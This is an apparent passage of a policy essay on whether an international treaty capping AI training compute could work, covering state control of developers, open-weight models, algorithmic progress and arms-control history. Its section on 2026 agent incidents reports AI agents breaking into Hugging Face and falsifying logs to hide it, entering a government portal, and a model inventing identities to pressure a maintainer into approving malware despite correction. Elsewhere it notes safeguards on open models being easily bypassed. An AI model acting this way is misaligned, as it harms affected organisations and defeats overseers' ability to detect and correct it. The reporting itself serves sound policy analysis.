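Some states have filled part of the gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large frontier developers publish safety plans and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It doesn't limit training or require an outside audit. The White House has opposed similar laws elsewhere. In February it told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill with the same 15-day deadline, and the bill failed in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in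 Congress in July, would have barred states from imposing new audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. In November, one of the Act's sponsors published a revised outline that would let stricter state laws remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### The agent incidents of 2026

During a test in July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. VOA reports that they also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July.

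OpenAI then reviewed its records and found an earlier intrusion, in June, when one of its agents gained access to non-public files on an Australian government portal for health statistics. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backks Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that OpenAI identified the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, by email to a public mailbox. That was at least ten weeks after the intrusion, longer than the roughly four weeks in which 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP by the earlier breakout estimates.

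The comparison is imperfect, because a company knows about its own large training runs, whereas OpenAI had to search 50 petabytes of data for this intrusion. The delay between August and September is harder to excuse. OpenAI acknowledges that it should have been faster and now promises to alert affected organisations as soon as it is confident that an incident has occurred. It has left governments to set any fixed deadline.

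Outsiders may not be able to trace an agent to its developer. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), the research lab Transluce found that agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website in May and June. The attempts resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but Transluce couldn't confidently attribute them.

Anthropic had incidents of its own. Between May and August, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa form found the real one on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete applications. Anthropic itself reported this to the government, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). In another test, its model Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malware. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic found it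 "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack", even after telling the model it was dealing with real people.

Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that faulty test environments caused such incidents, and that developers could have prevented them by following cybersecurity standards that are years old. If so, a treaty would be more workable, because a government can require better test environments. This explanation fits the visa form incident, in which the practice copy had failed to load, better than the Mythos 5 incident, in which the model persisted after correction.

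None of these incidents was a forbidden training run, but an agent that can break into other people's servers might eventually use them to train a model. That training could exceed the treaty's limit without any company or government having decided to break it.

The administration responded by creating the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, and one of them is designing a system for reporting incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) notes that the task force discussed no new laws at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. Two days later it was still only considering mandatory reporting, according to *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (MeriTalk, 2026).

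### Powers the United States has used

The government acted much faster against Anthropic in June. The Commerce Department used its export control rules to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, one of Anthropic's newest models, because it feared that adversaries could get round the model's safeguards. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew both Fable and Mythos from public release. The paper says that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this account, but Asia Society separately describes the order, and Bloomberg reported on 16 June that a letter from the commerce secretary had led Anthropic to disable Mythos.

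One letter was enough to take a leading company's best models off the market. This is good evidence that the US government can stop a release, but weaker evidence that it can stop training. Export controls cover transfers to foreign countries and foreign nationals, so they don't obviously prevent an American company from training a model in the United States for its own American staff. With a suitable law, stopping a large training run would probably be easy, since it needs a big data centre that officials can find and disconnect from the grid.

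The same rules give the government wide authority over chip sales, but it has used that authority unevenly, and smuggling into China has been extensive. Lau and colleagues report that both parties have criticized how the administration has policed these sales.

### China's powers and its divided agencies

China has more formal power over its developers. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, requires security assessments from developers of large language models and uses a registration system to control which AI services can reach the public. Chinese regulators have also blocked powerful companies' plans at short notice. In November 2020, they halted a share sale of about $34 billion by the financial technology company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin.

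But the registration rules cover services offered to the public in China and exempt research and internal use. Like the American letter to Anthropic, they let officials block a release. A treaty would require officials to control the training that comes before a release.

Asia Society describes several Chinese agencies with overlapping roles. The internet regulator handles content and data, while other bodies handle industrial policy, planning, research, policing, intelligence and the armed forces. None of them both specialises in evaluating the risks of frontier models and has authority across these fields. Unlike the American testing centre, the China AI Safety and Development Association doesn't test models itself. It is a network of institutions, some of which do their own testing.

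The foreign ministry would probably represent China in negotiations, but it can't direct the internet regulator, the economic planners or the military. A promise from its diplomats would mean little unless the top leadership made the other agencies carry it out. Xi Jinping could presumably do that, so the divisions between agencies may matter less for a treaty he personally wanted. He would still need to know what developers were doing, and officials don't always get that information. Early attempts to make Chinese firms list their data reportedly met resistance. If the filings about Moonshot AI's rented Nvidia servers are accurate, some of China's leading developers also use chips that officials would struggle to trace.

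The evidence on China comes mostly from published rules and organisation charts, and its security services may know far more about developers than outsiders can tell. Still, Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that both governments would need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents before the planned incident channel between the two countries could work.

### Would only democracies comply?

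Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy in July 2026, argue that a treaty would bind only the United States. American companies would more or less obey it because American law would make them, but Dodge and Hochberg believe the Chinese Communist Party would sign intending to cheat and would make sure its own members ignored the rules. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's record on arms control. They also argue that a slowdown would help China in any case, because it is behind in AI models and the chips to run them. Instead of a treaty, they want the United States to deny China chips and develop AI as quickly as possible.

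Part of this argument is persuasive, because a free press and independent courts make a large violation harder to hide. Suppose, for illustration, that a secret project needs 200 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If fear of punishment reduces each person's chance to 0.1%, the total falls to about 18%. This difference between countries would matter most for runs too small for foreign agencies to notice, where each side would depend on the other's domestic enforcement.

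Democracies can keep large secrets too. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and Harry Truman got a full briefing on it only after he became president. In September 2001, the *New York Times* revealed that the United States had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials called the work defensive, but some experts thought it violated the treaty banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union violated the same treaty on a far larger scale, through a network called Biopreparat. An American president who believed superintelligence would be decisive could start a classified project, and the courts that hold companies to the law might never hear of it.

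The historical examples also support a narrower conclusion than Dodge and Hochberg draw. They acknowledge that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to respond. This shows that enforcement can fail, but it doesn't show that verification is impossible. The Soviet Union broke some agreements but largely kept to the INF Treaty.

Their alternative has a similar weakness. They say AI computing can't be inspected or capped, yet they want strict controls on cloud access and on chips, including those already sold. Enforcing these controls also requires finding chips and learning who uses them. But export controls can slow China down even if they leak, whereas a single violation might defeat a treaty.

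Chinese officials could make the same asymmetry argument about the United States. Asia Society reports that close cooperation between Washington and leading AI companies reinforces Beijing's view of those companies as part of the American national-security state. The United States also left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and has not yet passed the law that would make its developers comply with an AI treaty.

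The asymmetry argument is therefore a good reason to reject a treaty that relies on each side to enforce it domestically. It is a weaker objection to limits set high enough that foreign inspectors and intelligence agencies can check compliance, because verification is designed for partners who might cheat.

### Telling inability from unwillingness

A government may fail to control a developer because it can't or because it doesn't want to. The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes argued in the 1990s that states usually break treaties because the rules are unclear or because the states lack the capacity to comply, so help often works better than punishment. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that compliance is high mainly because most treaties require little that states wouldn't have done anyway. An AI treaty would require a great deal, so unwillingness is a bigger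 worry than incapacity.

The two can look alike from outside, but some observations favour one explanation over the other:

| Part of the control assumption | Suggests inability | Suggests unwillingness |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | A court or legislature blocks a law the government wants | The government repeals its own powers or opposes new ones |
| Knowledge | Officials demand information but can't obtain or interpret it | Officials don't ask, or suppress what they learn |
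| Power to stop | A developer defies an order and the government fails to enforce it | Officials know of a violation and give no order |
| Developers' own control | A company follows good practice and its agents still break the rules | A company skips known precautions to save time or money |

By this test, the American record on legal authority points mostly to unwillingness. The federal government revoked its reporting rule, fought a state bill and chose a voluntary accord. The letter to Anthropic is the most telling comparison because it shows how quickly the same administration could act when it wanted to. The agent incidents suggest real inability among the companies, mixed with carelessness if Thallam is right. China's lack of a central evaluator could reflect unwillingness or inability. Beijing's response to discovering that a favoured company had broken a rule on training would be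 more informative.

A government that wants to cheat can also pretend to be unable to comply. It could let a nominally private company do the training and then blame the company, much as Pakistan blamed the scientist A.Q. Khan for selling nuclear technology. Other states can test this excuse by offering help. A government that truly lost control has reason to accept foreign experts, hand over the company's records and prosecute those responsible. The excuse is much less believable if the government delays inspectors, or if the company's chips and money turn out to have come from the state.

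This kind of evidence can take months to gather. If the run is still under way, other states may have to demand that it stop before they know why it started, and decide later whether the government needs assistance or sanctions.

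## Open-weight models, non-state groups and countries outside a treaty

A government with full control of its own developers still can't give orders to anyone else's developers. The containment assumption is that nobody outside the treaty can do what it forbids. This covers governments that haven't joined, the companies they host, and groups that answer to no government, such as criminal gangs and terrorist organisations.

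The assumption can fail in three ways. Developers may already have released the weights of a capable model, which nobody can then recall. The computing power needed for a given capability may fall until outsiders can afford it. Or a country with enough chips and skilled engineers may refuse to join.

### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding how long ago a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private, was as good as the current best open-weight model. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. It used its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many standard tests. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. This rule favors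 open models. If the open model must score strictly higher, the average lag since January grows to six months.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, the only ability it measured. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai), matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The network had no active defenders, so these results don't show how the models would do against a well-protected target.

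Newer estimates differ on whether the gap is closing. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind on a version of the ECI limited to hacking. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that Chinese models' general lag could reach nine months. But on 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

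The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. Raschka used an index that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on it, and the best closed model scored 368. The gap looks much larger on the company's main index, where Tom's Hardware reports scores of 47 and 65. Developers can also tune their models to public tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones, which would turn four months into nearly eight. Closed developers also don't always release their best models. I would put little weight on any single figure, but a lag of three to nine months fits most of the evidence.

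These figures show how quickly large companies catch up, not how quickly a criminal gang could. Nearly all of the strongest open-weight models in 2026 came from China, according to *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, @IT's Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. If China joined a treaty and stopped its companies, the next developer outside it would probably be much further behind, perhaps by the couple of years that Scher and colleagues estimate.

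### Why nobody can undo a release

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, fix a safeguard or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer who publishes the weights permanently loses these options. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still helps a little, but anyone with the weights can often reverse that training easily.

Recent releases had weak safeguards even before anyone modified them. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in that result. But British and American government institutes found much the same with another Chinese model, Kimi K3, which helped with offensive hacking without objection, according to The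 Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

A treaty could forbid new open-weight releases, but models already released would stay in circulation. A model with a trillion weights fits on an ordinary disk, and inspectors have no way to count the copies. Groups and countries outside the treaty would therefore have at least the capabilities of the models already released, and those capabilities grow while governments negotiate. On Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the score of leading open models rose from about 146 for DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025 to 152 for Kimi K2.6 in April 2026.

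Companies may become less open for their own reasons. @IT notes that Meta has moved from open to closed models, that Moonshot AI and Alibaba have tightened their licences, and that developers are taking longer to publish weights after announcing a model. Stricter licences restrain businesses more than criminals. Government pressure has been inconsistent. In July the White House suggested that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models, and 235 companies signed a letter against restricting open models. The administration's voluntary reviews of frontier models for hacking risk reportedly don't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

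Banning open-weight releases would also take away models that defenders use. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use closed models to defend itself, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It used an open-weight GLM model instead.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

*Algorithmic progress* means better training methods and data, which let a developer reach the same capability with less computing power. Published estimates of its speed differ enormously, mainly because they measure different things.

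The slowest of the main estimates, about threefold a year, comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. They used more than 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023 to estimate how performance depended on model size, data and date. They found that the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. The study covers only pre-training, so it leaves out the later training that has done much to improve recent models.

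*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper by Ho and others, put many tests on a common scale and compared the computing used to build models with similar scores from different dates. It estimated that the computing needed to reach a given score fell roughly sixfold a year.

In December 2025, Aaron Scher of MIRI estimated that the computing needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. He fitted a trend for 2023 to 2025, using only the models that had reached the score with the least computing so far. He warned that the analysis was quick and might contain major mistakes. The estimate applies to matching capabilities that already exist. When a model has learned from a larger model's outputs, the method counts the resulting gains but not the larger model's computing.

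Epoch AI's figures give very different rates depending on which models are compared. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher in December 2024 with 3.3 × 10²⁴, which implies a fall of at least 2.8-fold a year. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in February 2025, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 equalled its score three months later with about an eighth as much. A yearly rate calculated from that pair would be a factor in the thousands.

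If the requirement falls by a constant factor each year, the time until a capability becomes affordable is:

years = log(FLOP needed today ÷ FLOP an outsider can afford) ÷ log(yearly factor)

| Yearly fall in compute needed | From 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP | From 10²⁸ to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

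A developer could reproduce today's 10²⁶ FLOP models within MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP limit after about four years at the slowest of these rates, or little more than one year at the fastest. Scher and colleagues expect this problem, and say that models trained at the limit when the treaty starts may be much more capable than models trained at that scale today.

### Would a halt slow algorithmic progress?

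These rates come from a period when thousands of researchers had more computing power every year, and a treaty would change those conditions. Researchers need chips to test ideas, and often have to try a method at large scale to learn whether it works there. In a 2025 study, Hans Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the measured gains to changes that help large training runs more than small ones, and concluded that small models had improved much more slowly. Outsiders with few chips might therefore gain much less than threefold each year.

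A halt would also give outsiders less to copy. Developers can train a model on the outputs of a better one, a method called distillation. Tom's Hardware reports a widespread belief that Chinese companies owe much of their recent progress to it, though several of them deny this. If the most advanced models stopped improving, distillation could help outsiders match them but not surpass them. This limit matters for a treaty meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, because the fastest estimates of outsiders' progress describe catching up with existing models, not building new kinds of systems.

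Still, some progress would continue after a halt. Outsiders would keep the papers already published and the open models already released, which can write code and generate training data. If those models become good enough to do useful AI research, progress could continue even with few people and no new frontier models to learn from. The research bans in the treaty drafts wouldn't bind people in countries that hadn't joined.

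### Using, fine-tuning and training a model

Non-state groups can already do some of what worries treaty drafters, but not the most expensive part. By the earlier breakout estimates, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $2 million if an H100 rents for $3 an hour.

| Activity | Approximate computing cost | Who could afford it |
|---|---|---|
| Use a released model for one hard task | $1 to $1,000 | Individuals |
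| Run a trillion-weight model all year on 16 H100s | $420,000 | Small companies, criminal gangs |
| Fine-tune a released model with 10²² FLOP | $20,000 | Small groups, university labs |
| Train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP | $2 million | Start-ups, rich gangs or cults |
| Train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP | $200 million | Large companies, governments |

The training rows cover only the final run. Staff, data and failed experiments could easily cost several times as much.

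Using a model takes the least skill. AISI estimated that a long attempt on its simulated networks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, compared with about $85 for the closed models they resembled. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could build a working attack on a popular web browser with about $1,000 of computing.

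A treaty would do little about this kind of use. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, which occupy 1.1 terabytes at 8-bit precision. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, and under MIRI's draft, only clusters larger than that would be monitored. A group could therefore run one of the best open models on hardware it never had to declare. Smaller models need much less memory. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

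Removing a model's refusals through fine-tuning takes little computing. Making the model substantially more capable takes more computing and a skilled team, but still much less than starting again. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and credited all of the improvement to post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 used only about 7 × 10²³ FLOP more than the V3 base model it started from, and scored 9 ECI points higher. The extra computing would cost about $1.5 million at the same rental price. The gain in score is larger than the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026.

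MIRI's proposed post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP would forbid a project like DeepSeek's R1, but those outside the treaty would not be legally bound by it. Their main obstacle would be expertise. DeepSeek has some of the best engineers in the field, and a criminal group that can pay for the chips may not be able to hire people who know how to use them.

Most groups could not train a model from scratch, though a few could begin to. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, recruited trained scientists and reportedly spent around $30 million on chemical weapons. That sum would now rent about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of computing. This is 14 times MIRI's limit, but less than GPT-4 took in 2023 and about 3% of Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, a closed model from 2025.

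### MIRI's case that a coalition can contain outsiders

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a treaty can work without every country, as long as its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them, and access to cloud computing. It accepts that a single careless project outside the treaty could cancel out everyone else's restraint, so members have to deny outsiders the means to carry one out.

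To encourage countries to join, the plan would first offer members supervised access to the coalition's computing for permitted uses, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Countries that stayed out would face bans on their AI services, restrictions on raw materials and, if necessary, sanctions. They would also be cut off from new chips, and the chips they already owned would gradually wear out. They couldn't secretly rent computing from members, because members would monitor their own clusters.

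The restrictions would apply to people as well as equipment. Citizens of member countries could not fund, teach or otherwise help banned research anywhere, and researchers who moved abroad to do it would risk arrest. The restrictions on people seem hard to enforce, because a few experts can take a lot of knowledge across a border, as the A.Q. Khan network did with centrifuge designs. If an outsider still came close to superintelligence, the coalition could use force as a last resort.

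The argument is convincing for most countries, provided the United States and China are both members, because no other country could soon reproduce the chip industry. But chips that have already been sold are a problem. According to the customs figures cited earlier, about 18% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 went to countries other than the United States and China. If the same share holds for the world's stock, that is about 3.6 million H100-equivalents. A country that kept 1% of them could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 80 days. American companies probably own many of these chips and could shut them down, but the coalition would need to secure the chips before excluding outsiders. The team agrees that countries with very large numbers of chips must join.

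Waiting for chips to wear out would not be enough if methods kept improving. An outsider's effective computing power changes each year by:

yearly change = (1 − share of chips that fail) × yearly gain from algorithms

If 20% of the chips fail each year, effective computing power shrinks only if algorithms improve less than 1.25-fold a year. If they improve threefold, it grows 2.4-fold a year even with no new chips. The MIRI team says that algorithmic progress could, in the extreme case, cancel the coalition's advantage, but that a state short of computing power would need many years of research to achieve this. That timeline is plausible if progress depends heavily on large experiments, but much too optimistic if outsiders can sustain close to historical rates of progress.

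### What happens if China stays out

The plan looks far weaker without China. By the lowest estimate cited earlier, Huawei's production in 2026 alone would equal about 155,000 H100s, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under three weeks. China also has experienced developers and most of the best open-weight models. It could publish each new model for anyone to download, which would give everyone else outside the treaty a steady supply.

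Recent American restrictions partly test how much pressure can achieve. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu AI has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, after Washington tightened the rules on renting them to Chinese companies. Better defences against distillation have reportedly caused problems for DeepSeek too. These measures may have slowed Chinese developers, but a nine-month lag would still be far from containment. The restrictions have also given DeepSeek another reason to move its software to Huawei's chips, and each such move makes later restrictions less effective.

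To join a treaty, China would have to abandon much of its policy of promoting open-weight models. @IT reports that Beijing treats these models as a way to lead the world in AI by 2030 and supports their developers through funds, including one of about $8 billion. For its part, the United States would have to give up a lead that many of its politicians regard as essential.

The threat of force doesn't solve the problem of countries outside a treaty. A coalition might sabotage a data centre in a small country, but it would hesitate to attack one in a nuclear-armed state such as Russia or India, let alone China. Sanctions are also unreliable. They made North Korea's nuclear weapons more expensive but didn't prevent them, though the MIRI team offers the country as an example of how the world can punish a state that defies a treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation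 Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. A single failure of this kind would defeat the plan for AI.

### Do treaties between states miss the main danger?

Someone who worries mostly about terrorists and criminals has good reason to doubt that a treaty on large training runs would help. The models these groups need are already public, and the computing for a hard task costs at most a few thousand dollars. Such a treaty would not remove those models or reveal who is using them. Every state could comply fully while a small group used an old model to attack hospitals. If the next generation of open models also gave real help with biological weapons, controlling chips after their release would be too late.

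The reply is that small groups depend on large ones for capable models. A known company trained GLM-5.3 on chips it had to acquire, and its government could have stopped it from publishing the weights. AISI and CAISI, the American government's testing centre, both found that the best open model of June 2026 was better at hacking than other open models but worse than the strongest closed ones. The most dangerous capabilities appear first in models that only a few companies can afford to train. A treaty that stopped those companies would also limit what anyone could later download, copy or imitate.

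I find the reply persuasive for superintelligence but weak for misuse of existing models. Governments need other defences against misuse, such as repairing software faster and screening orders for dangerous biological materials, whether or not they sign a treaty. For superintelligence, training costs still protect a treaty, but we don't know for how long, because we don't know how much computation the dangerous capability would take today or how fast that requirement will fall. Suppose it would take 10²⁸ FLOP today and a group can spend $30 million on computation. The group would reach the capability in about six years if the requirement fell threefold a year, and in under two years if it fell 60-fold a year. A halt that slowed algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year would extend the time to about 16 years.

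## Arms-control cases where these assumptions failed

No AI treaty has yet tested these assumptions, but earlier arms control agreements relied on similar ones about missiles, laboratories and uranium. Their failures show how a government hides a violation, how others find out, and how long they then take to act.

### Visibility: Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and later agreed to declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors checked the declared material but had almost no way to look for anything else. The system's designers assumed that a country wanting a bomb would divert material from its declared civilian plants, because a full set of plants would be too hard to build in secret. Countries with large nuclear industries, such as West Germany and Japan, had also pressed for limits on inspectors' access.

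Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq twice a year. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that they went only to the Tuwaitha research centre and checked little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq appeared to comply fully, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Policy and the IAEA* (2002). After Iraq lost the war, the UN Security Council forced it to admit inspectors anywhere. The Washington Institute reports that they found nuclear activities at about thirty sites, only one of which Iraq had declared.

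Inspectors needed intelligence as well as access to find Iraq's enrichment programme. The first team arrived in May 1991 and found bombed buildings stripped of equipment. At Tarmiya, supposedly a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed a far larger electricity supply than such a factory would need. After they left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. The discs were magnets for calutrons, machines that enrich uranium by a method the United States had abandoned decades earlier. Inspectors then arrived unannounced at an army camp and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles carrying the equipment away. In July Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of unreported uranium.

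By then the secret programme was about nine years old. American intelligence had known about parts of it. Kelley (2023), a former inspector, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the United States suspected a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim and bombed it, while the IAEA had no idea the plant was processing uranium. Even with unlimited access, the IAEA took until 1995 to confirm its long-held belief that Iraq's centrifuge work had taken place at Rashdiya, a site Iraq had concealed.

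The main reform was the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary supplement to a state's agreement with the IAEA. States that adopt it must also report on uranium mines, centrifuge factories and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and take samples elsewhere. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker, later the lead author of the RAND proposal, found no known case of a state trying to build a secret uranium or plutonium plant while the protocol applied to it, so he calls the protocol nearly untested against such plants. Evaluations are also slow. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states with the protocol for undeclared material or activities. Inspectors still depend mainly on national intelligence agencies to tell them where to look.

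An AI treaty that covered only declared data centres would repeat the original mistake of monitoring only what states declare. *How to Catch a GPU* traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them and expects that investigators could trace much of the rest. That would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. A million H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days, though hiding them all in one place would be very difficult.

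The Additional Protocol also relies on inspectors wiping walls to collect microscopic particles, which remain long after uranium has been enriched. AI inspectors would have no equivalent technique, because a finished training run leaves logs and files that the operator can delete.

### Workload: the Soviet biological weapons programme

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned developing and producing biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. Other governments had to judge from outside whether a laboratory was making vaccines or weapons. The convention also relied on states having little military use for such weapons, as the United States had concluded when it gave up its own in 1969.

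*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that the Soviet leadership decided between 1969 and 1971 to build a large new programme based on genetic engineering. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, five military facilities worked on weapons, as did nearly 50 institutes and factories under civilian cover. Many of these institutes and factories belonged to Biopreparat, officially a pharmaceutical organisation.

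The civilian cover was partly real. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed it, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov used the promise of weapons to get money for the field. He reportedly said the party would fund one weapon but not ten drugs. Several scientists told Zilinskas and a co-author that Ovchinnikov had little personal interest in weapons. A visitor to one of these institutes might have seen a lot of civilian research.

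Western governments had some warning in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The West learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989, about 17 years after the programme began. Pasechnik's information told American and British experts what to look for when they visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They saw equipment that suited a weapons programme, but their hosts gave peaceful explanations for it. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. Zilinskas reports that Russian officials have since resumed denying it and that the military laboratories remain closed to outsiders.

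This case should also lower expectations of whistleblowers. If, say, 30,000 people worked in the programme for 16 years before one senior scientist exposed it, each person's yearly chance of exposing it was about one in 500,000. The earlier illustration of a secret AI project used a rate hundreds of times higher, 0.1%, for a country where people fear punishment. Most staff probably knew too little to expose much, so the rate among people who understood the programme would be higher.

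The discovery didn't lead to inspections. Government experts studied possible verification measures in 1992 and 1993, and states then negotiated a protocol to add some. The United States rejected both the draft and the negotiating format in 2001 (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau 2002, *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*). One reason, according to openDemocracy, is that a visit might prove nothing, because a biotechnology plant has much the same equipment whether it makes medicines or weapons, and the convention permits defensive research.

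Biopreparat shows how little outsiders can learn without inspections, but not how well inspections would have worked. The Biological Weapons Convention allows dangerous microbes in types and quantities that have a peaceful justification, so inspectors would have to judge purpose. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on training runs would avoid this difficulty, because any larger run would violate it regardless of purpose. Exempting medical or scientific models would require inspectors to judge purpose again.

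### Timing: Germany after Versailles

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. Hundreds of Allied officers supervised disarmament inside the country. The treaty relied on these officers to notice rearmament and on their governments to stop it.

The inspectors oversaw the destruction of most of Germany's heavy weapons, but Germany preserved its military expertise abroad. The army trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union, while German engineers designed submarines in the Netherlands. Zilinskas notes that German and Soviet units also practised using chemical weapons together at Tomka, a Soviet test site. Inspectors in Germany couldn't visit any of these places.

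In December 1926, the *Manchester Guardian* exposed Germany's secret cooperation with the Soviet Union. The Allies still withdrew their inspectors the following month, because Britain in particular wanted better relations with Germany. When Hitler announced conscription and an air force in 1935, Britain responded within months by signing a naval agreement that let Germany build a fleet 35% as large as Britain's.

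Germany's violations in the 1920s were small and may not have counted as significant by the Nitze standard. But they produced trained officers and tested designs, which let Germany rearm quickly once Hitler decided to. A government could prepare for an AI breakout in the same way, by having a research team run small experiments while it kept its large data centres within the treaty's limits. Inspectors who looked only for forbidden runs would miss this preparation.

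### Timing: Russia's 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspections ended in 2001, and each side then relied on its own intelligence. Russia probably began developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s, according to American intelligence cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

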